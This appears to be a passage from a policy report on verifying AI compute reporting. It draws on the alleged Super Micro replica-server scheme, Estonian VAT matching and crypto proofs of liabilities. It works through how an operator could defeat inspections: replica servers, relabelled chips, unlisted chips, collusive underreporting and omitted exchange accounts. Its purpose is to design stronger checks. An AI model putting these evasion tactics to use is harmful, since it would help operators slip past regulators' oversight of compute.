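A directory of chips helps inspectors only if they can tell whether the listed chips are there. US prosecutors allege that three men and their associates tried to pass two such checks in 2025 by filling warehouses with non-working copies of AI servers after the real ones had gone to China. The case concerns possession of chips and involves no compute report. But an operator could use the same trick to hide chips from a regulator and then leave the computation done on them out of a private total.

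### What prosecutors allege

On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and no court has tried them, so what follows is the prosecutors' account.

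According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Nobody involved had the licence US law requires for such exports. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

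The number of servers is less certain than their price. In the U.S. Department of Justice's release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of replicas that prosecutors describe.

In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance staff carried out one of the checks. Prosecutors say the machines on display were replicas. The staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, but neither Justice Department release gives that figure.

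The staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. During one audit, Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere being entertained at Company-1's expense, according to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026).

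The US Department of Commerce carried out the other check, a post-shipment verification, in December 2025. In these checks, officials confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the replicas into Super Micro boxes. According to EconoTimes, these preparations took place on 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

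Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026) report in *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* that workers took them off the real servers. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes only people removing and attaching stickers on the boxes and replicas. By its account, the real servers had already left, so any original stickers used in December must have been removed earlier.

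Neither release explains what first exposed the scheme. Prosecutors cite the camera footage and encrypted messages but do not say when investigators obtained them. The trade was suspected before either inspection. Singh and colleagues note that Reuters reported in 2024 that banned Nvidia chips were reaching China in Super Micro servers. It is unclear whether inspectors ever noticed that the servers were replicas.

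### The proceedings so far

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The March indictment had only three counts and did not include obstruction. EconoTimes adds that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, though it dates the plea agreement to 12 November, a month after other outlets reported the plea. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

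Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November, but on 1 December EconoTimes reported that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive later wrote that the men had deceived the company. In August, the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Nvidia told Reuters that strict compliance with export law was a top priority and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

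Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, while the company says it has been responsive. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese investigators searched Super Micro offices, but the company denies that they raided its premises and says it gave them access to employees' devices.

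In another US case, involving a different company, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology firm in California's San Gabriel Valley on 1 October 2026. The charges, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), concern servers sent to China and remain unproven.

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, as reported in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. In a related investigation, they allege that workers in a New Jersey warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

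### What a count of labels can establish

If the allegations are true, the August count of 2,107 was a count of stickers on objects that looked like servers. The count may have been accurate, but it gave no evidence that the objects contained chips, that the chips worked or that anyone used them.

The alleged SANDKYAN labels would cause the opposite mistake. They were false labels on real Nvidia chips, so an inspector searching for Nvidia's labels would have missed the chips. A roster of serial numbers is reliable only if nobody can move a number from one machine to another.

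Operator A could use replicas to make chips it has moved appear idle. Suppose A keeps 100,000 chips on its roster but moves 75,000 of them to an undeclared hall, leaves replicas in their place and reports zero for each moved chip. Its entry falls to 78 and the published total to 528. An inspector who counted labels would find all 100,000, and the zeros would look the same as those for chips that had stayed switched off. If the agreement required a signed reading even from idle chips, the replicas could not produce one.

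The building's power supply might have been better evidence than the labels. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so 2,107 servers would contain 16,856 chips. At up to 1,200 watts each, the chips could draw about 20 megawatts, and a buyer that claimed to be using them would need a site with at least that much power. The alleged false leases suggest that someone asked where the servers would run. Records from the local electricity supplier would have been harder for Company-1 to fabricate than leases.

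### Checks that a replica would fail

The simplest remedy is to switch the server on and request an attestation from its chips, the signed statement of identity described earlier. A replica has no chip, so it has no key to sign one. Inspectors could power up a random sample of servers, which would take far less than 20 megawatts. Even if only a tenth of the 2,107 servers were replicas, a sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

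The test can still fail if the inspector accepts an answer over an ordinary network connection. A replica could contain a small computer that forwards the question to the real chip in China and passes back its reply. To prevent this, the inspector would have to connect directly to the chip or measure how long the reply takes.

Another approach is to demand the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice, as in Shavit's proposal to have sampled chips sent to a neutral site. The notice must be shorter than the time a smuggler needs to bring a chip back across a border, but long enough for an honest operator to remove a chip from a working cluster, which may interrupt a job. The rules would have to treat any chip that doesn't arrive as missing, whatever the reason.

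A location check can be done without a visit. A trusted server measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply, and no signal can travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. That rules out Hong Kong and the Chinese mainland. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, someone would have to extract the chip's key and answer from nearby.

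The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, relies on this kind of check. As introduced, it directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It also required exporters to tell the department if they learned that chips had been diverted or tampered with. These duties target illegal exports, so they would address the problem in the Super Micro case much better than they would address operator A's.

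A can pass all three checks while hiding most of its compute. If its undeclared hall is ten kilometres from the declared one, the chips there can pass attestation without any falsification and respond within the time limit, and A can deliver them to the neutral site the same day. The checks show that A holds working chips somewhere in the area. The inspector still needs a reading from each chip to find out whether A reports the work those chips do.

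### Correct readings from an incomplete list

These checks cannot detect a chip that never appears on the roster. Suppose someone secretly delivers 2,107 real servers to A, and their 16,856 chips run at the same rate as the others in the running example. They would perform about 52 units in a quarter. If A's listed chips performed only 100 units instead of 311, the published total would be 550, while the true total would be 602.

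Every listed chip has signed a correct reading, so a range proof, a sum proof and a random audit of the listed chips would all succeed. But the review that should begin at 600 does not happen.

To close this gap, a registry would have to track each chip from its manufacturer to the site where it runs. The table shows what the registry would need to record and how an operator could drop a chip from the list if a record were missing.

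| Stage | Record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | A public key for every finished chip, checked against factory output | Chips leave the factory unlisted |
| Server assembly | The keys of the chips in each server | A sticker stands in for eight chips |
| Sale or resale | A transfer that both seller and buyer sign | The last known owner is a middleman |
| Installation | The site, confirmed by the chip's own replies | The paperwork names a site where the chip never arrives |
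| Repair or disposal | Return to the maker, or destruction before a witness | A working chip leaves the list as "broken" |

A paper registry would not have stopped the alleged scheme. It could have correctly recorded every step from US assembly through Taiwan to Company-1 and still missed the step from Company-1 to China. The registry therefore needs regular replies from the chips after delivery, and someone has to investigate when the replies stop.

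Inspections also need record-keepers who do not depend on sales. The indictment accuses a co-founder and a manager of working against their own company's compliance staff. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and getting the list of keys directly from the factory, so that a server company could not change it. New export rules might supply some of the transfer records. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that advanced-chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

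With all these records, the regulator could balance the world's chips much as an accountant balances stock:

chips missing = chips made − chips at listed sites − chips in transit − chips destroyed

The result would not show who held the missing chips, but it would put an upper limit on how much those chips could have computed. At full speed for 90 days, 16,856 chips like A's could perform about 131 units. Adding that to the published 550 gives 681, enough for a review. If the missing chips were in a country outside the agreement, the four operators could reasonably object to facing a review because of somebody else's compute.

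Older chips would remain a problem for years. A registry that begins with new production has no trusted record of chips already sold, and many of those chips lack a well-protected key. Makers could supply old sales records, but the chips may have been resold several times since. A regulator could also invite operators to register their old chips. Honest operators probably would, but an operator that wanted a hidden reserve could decline.

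Smuggled chips are even less likely to enter the registry, because a buyer who registered one would be admitting to an illegal purchase. An amnesty might get some of them registered, but it would reward the buyers. New export rules would not affect the chips that Hsu's customers have already received. A power meter can reveal unlisted chips at a site that inspectors know about, but a smuggler's customer has a strong incentive to run them at a site inspectors don't know about.

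## Comparing a report with the other party's records: Estonian VAT and crypto exchanges

The company that sold Operator A its chips knows how many it delivered, and a customer renting some of them has bills and knows roughly what it ran. A regulator could compare their records with A's report without seeing all of the records. In Estonia, researchers built a prototype that matched buyers' and sellers' tax declarations inside a secure computation. Crypto exchanges publish proofs of the total they owe, and each customer can check that the total includes their balance.

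### Matching invoices in Estonia

Value-added tax (VAT) is roughly a tax on the difference between a company's sales and its purchases. A seller pays less if it leaves out a sale, but the buyer pays less if it declares the purchase. In 2013 the Estonian Tax and Customs Board estimated that the country was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid VAT (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2015, *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*). The board looked for missing sales by going through the accounts of a suspect company and its trading partners. Checking one year's risky transactions this way would have taken 11 years.

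A new law would have made companies list their invoices with every partner with whom they traded more than €1,000 in a month. Businesses objected to the extra work and worried that a tax officer could copy the database and take it to a private employer. The President vetoed the law in December 2013, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

Bogdanov and colleagues, who worked for the Estonian software company Cybernetica, proposed to compare the invoices while they stayed hidden. Each company would enter the amount of every sale and purchase, along with the partner's registration number. Its own software would split these into secret shares for three servers, run by the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state registry centre. For each seller X and buyer Y, the servers compute two hidden sums:

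S = sales to Y that X declared

P = purchases from X that Y declared

If S is less than P, the system flags the buyer, which may be reclaiming tax that the seller never paid. In an example from Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, the seller declares €10,000 and the buyer €20,000. The tax board learns which companies have a high risk score, but not the amounts they declared. It can then request those companies' detailed records.

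The prototype also flags a company if its listed sales are less than about 30% of the total on its main VAT form. The limit is probably so low because many sales, such as those to consumers, have no matching declaration. Finally, the prototype marks the trading partners of any flagged company as potentially risky.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the prototype on generated data for up to 2,000 companies. They estimated that it could process a month of real data, with 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions, in ten days on hardware worth about €20,000. At the time, the tax board processed VAT returns in three days.

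The board accepted that the prototype protected privacy better than existing technology, but did not adopt it. Besides the speed, the board's analysts disliked having to agree on their methods with the other two hosts, because they normally kept those methods secret. The President let through a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted system.

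Speed soon stopped being a serious obstacle. *Sharemind* (Siim, 2016) reports that an improved version processed 80,000 companies and 100 million transactions in 2 hours 48 minutes, using $126 of cloud computing in a single region. A run across two regions took just over five hours. The improved version assumes that nobody can identify a company from its number of trading partners, which would be risky with only four operators.

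Estonia has since moved towards collecting more data openly. The tax authority plans to collect nearly all invoices, whatever their value, to match them more accurately, according to Meridian Global Services' *Estonia*. Raamatupidaja's *Ettevõtete käibemaksuaruandlus muutub* (2026) reports that from April 2027 companies will send the underlying transaction data instead of a VAT return.

### A sum tree with four balances

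A crypto exchange holds coins for its customers, and if it loses some, it may try to hide the loss. In a proof of liabilities, the exchange commits to the total it owes its customers, which anyone can then compare with the coins it holds. An exchange hiding a loss will understate this total to look solvent, just as A understates its compute.

The classic design, by Maxwell and Todd, uses a Merkle sum tree. Suppose Alice has 10 coins, Bob 20, Carol 30 and Dave 40. The exchange first computes a hash for each customer from their name, their balance and a random number. It then joins the customers in pairs, adds up each pair's balances and computes a new hash. Finally, it joins the two pairs in the same way:

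| Part of the tree | Sum | What the exchange hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 30 | 10, Alice's hash, 20, Bob's hash |
| Carol and Dave | 70 | 30, Carol's hash, 40, Dave's hash |
| Root | 100 | 30, the first pair's hash, 70, the second pair's hash |

The exchange publishes the root's hash and its sum, 100. To let Alice check her balance, it sends her the random number for her entry, Bob's balance and hash, and the sum and hash for Carol and Dave. Alice recomputes her own hash, then the hash for her pair, then the root. If the result matches the published root, the total of 100 includes her balance of 10. With a million customers, she would need about 20 steps.

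If the exchange enters zero for Dave, the published sum falls to 60. Alice, Bob and Carol's checks would still pass, because the tree contains their correct balances. Only Dave's check would fail, so nobody would detect the omission unless he checked.

The details of the hashing matter. Suppose the exchange hashes only each pair's sum and the two customers' hashes, leaving out the separate balances. It can then tell different customers different things:

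| Customer | Own balance | Partner's balance, as shown | Other pair's sum, as shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Bob | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Carol | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Dave | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

All four checks succeed, although the exchange owes 100 and reports 40. Alice doesn't know the random number in Bob's hash, so she can't tell that his balance is wrong. Hashing the two balances separately, as in the correct tree, prevents the exchange from underreporting in this way. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that some high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs incorrectly.

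Even the correct tree reveals Bob's balance to Alice. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by having the exchange publish a list of Pedersen commitments, the kind that A's meters could sign. Each customer checks their own commitment, and anyone can multiply them all to get a commitment to the total. The DAPOL+ design puts hidden balances into a tree, so the exchange has to publish only the root. *dapol 0.4.0*, an open-source version, suggests a use outside finance in which hospitals commit to their number of COVID cases and patients check that the count includes them.

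### How many customers have to look

The chance that at least one omitted customer notices follows the same formula as in a spot audit. If 5% of customers check and 20 are omitted, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the authorities act only on two or more complaints, the chance that they act is 26%.

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, use the same formula to argue for simpler checks. Their design publishes balances in standard denominations under random-looking codes, so customers can look for their own entries and add up the list without special software. If 100 customers are omitted, raising participation from 0.1% to 5% increases the chance of detection from about 10% to over 99%. These participation rates are assumptions, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether a simpler check would persuade that many people to use it.

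The formula also assumes that the exchange can't predict who will check. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) points out that customers usually start a check on the exchange's own website, so the exchange can see who they are. It can then omit customers who have never checked. If it takes a day to answer requests, it can restore an omitted balance before sending the proof. It may also dismiss a few complaints as the customer's mistake, since customers often forget trades they made after the exchange recorded their balances.

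Jump Crypto estimated how many accounts an exchange could omit and still have a 90% chance of avoiding detection if 1% of customers check. The exchange could omit 10 accounts if it cannot predict who will check and a single complaint exposes it. If it can predict who will check almost perfectly, it could omit 1,054 accounts, or 411,795 if exposure also requires 50 complaints. Jump Crypto does not claim that these extreme settings are realistic. Among other remedies, it proposes that auditors pose as ordinary customers.

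Some customers may have a reason not to complain. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes an exchange that records a customer's balance as zero with her consent and, in return, gives her priority when she withdraws her coins. The deal carries little risk for her because, if she begins to doubt the exchange, she can still check her balance and complain as if she were a victim.

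Existing designs, such as Binance's general zero-knowledge proof that the balances add up, don't prevent this. Neither does Notus, which also commits to each customer's transaction history. Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balance, and that auditors reject any published list that contains an unsigned change. Alice would have to sign a withdrawal to bring her balance to zero, and could not later claim that the exchange had cheated her. In their tests with about 65,000 customers, a server could process 369 updates per second, compared with fewer than 4 for Notus.

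### Operator A with half its chips rented out

Suppose A rents out half its chips and uses the other half itself. Its customers' jobs account for 156 of its 311 units, and its own jobs account for the other 155.

A could prove its rented compute the way an exchange proves its liabilities, with one entry for each customer. Requiring the customers to report as well, as in Estonia, would be safer because the check would not depend on which customers chose to look at their entries. Each customer would send the aggregation servers shares of its own figure. The servers could add these up and test whether A's entry was at least as large as the sum, without learning either number. They would reject the false entry of 78 because the customers' figures add up to 156.

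The in-house half has no second witness. A is both the provider and the user, so no other company has a bill for the work or notices if A leaves it out. If all the customers report honestly, A can enter 156 and hide everything else. The published total is then 606, which still triggers the review. The result depends on how much A rents out:

| Share of A's compute rented out | Units customers confirm | A's lowest entry | Lowest total |
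|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 233 | 233 | 683 |
| 50% | 156 | 156 | 606 |
| 25% | 78 | 78 | 528 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 450 |

A can avoid the review on its own if it uses at least 161 units, about 52% of its compute, in-house. This is a serious limitation, because an AI developer with its own data centres may rent out very little. Estonia's 30% rule would flag such a developer every quarter, honest or not.

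The chip seller's records can provide some evidence about the in-house half. If they show that A bought 100,000 chips, and customers rented 50,000 of them, A must account for the other 50,000. Under the 20% utilisation floor described earlier, those chips count for at least 78 units, which raises A's lowest entry to 234 and the total to 684.

### Six more units

Without the seller's records, A can hide its 155 in-house units but needs to hide six more to avoid the review. It could try to take them from its customers' share.

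If customers can check but don't have to, as at an exchange, A's chance of being caught depends on how many customers those six units belong to. Suppose again that 5% of customers check. If the six units belong to one customer, A has a 5% chance of being caught. If they belong to 20 customers, the chance is 64%, and with 600 customers A is almost certain to be caught. A would therefore omit one large customer rather than many small ones, although large customers may be more likely to check. A regulator could rent some chips under another name and see whether its jobs appeared. A should also have to sign a receipt for each job when it ends, so that a customer who complains has evidence.

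The more serious problem is a customer that benefits from the same lie. Suppose a developer trains a model using 15 units on A's chips, above the EU's threshold of 10. If A and the developer both report 9, the developer appears to be below the threshold and A has hidden its six units. The published total is exactly 600, so there is no review. The two reports match, and the servers detect nothing wrong. Even a bill with the correct number of chip-hours may look normal, because the two companies can claim that the chips ran at 24% utilisation instead of 40%.

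The signatures that Mohamed and Karame propose would help less with cloud compute than at a crypto exchange. An exchange customer who signs a balance of zero gives up her claim to her coins, but a cloud customer has already used the compute and loses nothing by signing a figure that is too low.

VAT matching works better because the buyer wants the purchase on record. An agreement could create a similar conflict of interest by counting all of A's chips toward A's total at a typical utilisation, and letting A subtract only the compute that its customers accept as theirs. A would then want its customers to report high figures, and they would want to report low ones. This requires a reliable count of A's chips, and it would not work if A owned the customer. A could move its research laboratory into a subsidiary, which would make the half of its compute used in-house look rented, and have the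 subsidiary confirm any figure A chose.

Intermediaries make such arrangements harder to detect. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) treats VAT fraud as the work of groups, because it needs several traders to cooperate. Bogdanov and colleagues mention shadow companies that do almost no business of their own and are set up only to enable fraud. A could similarly rent 15 units' worth of chips to a reseller that reports 9. If the reseller's customers report their 15 units, the servers can detect that it has sold more than it claims to have bought. This check is easier for compute than for goods, because a reseller cannot keep compute in stock from the previous quarter. But if those customers are outside the agreement and do not report, the servers will have no customer figures to compare with the reseller's 9.

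Resale also weakens the seller's evidence about chips. If A bought its 50,000 in-house chips through a middleman that kept no records, the 20% floor would not apply, and the lowest total would fall from 684 back to 606.

### Reports that differ by mistake

Honest companies' records often disagree. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (2021) used 2002 VAT declarations from the Canary Islands, in which buyers and sellers each reported their larger transactions. Excluding matching pairs and transactions that only one side had declared, the data contained 197,791 mismatched operations among 32,886 firms. Some of these may have been fraud, but the total alone does not show how many. The Estonian Traders Association had predicted that tax officers would waste time correcting human errors.

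Compute reports could differ because of timing. Suppose a customer's training job uses 6 units in one quarter and 6 in the next, and A reports them that way. If the customer counts the whole job when it finishes, it reports nothing in the first quarter and 12 units in the second. An honest A would then appear to be 6 units short in the second quarter. A dishonest A could leave out its 6 units in the first quarter without contradicting the customer.

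The gap could be larger if A and its customers use different counting rules. If A counts every operation the chips executed, its rented half comes to 156 units. If customers count only the operations their models needed, and their chips repeated every forward pass, they would report 117. A could then hide 39 of the rented units as well as its in-house work, for a total of 567 hidden units.

A regulator might allow a small difference to avoid investigating every mistake, but a dishonest operator could use that allowance to underreport. With a tolerance of 5%, A could report 149 rented units instead of 156 and bring the total to 599. The tolerance could be much smaller if both sides instead reported daily chip-hours by chip type, since their bills should already agree on those. The servers would still have to convert the hours into FLOP, using a utilisation figure that A and its customers could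 not jointly choose.
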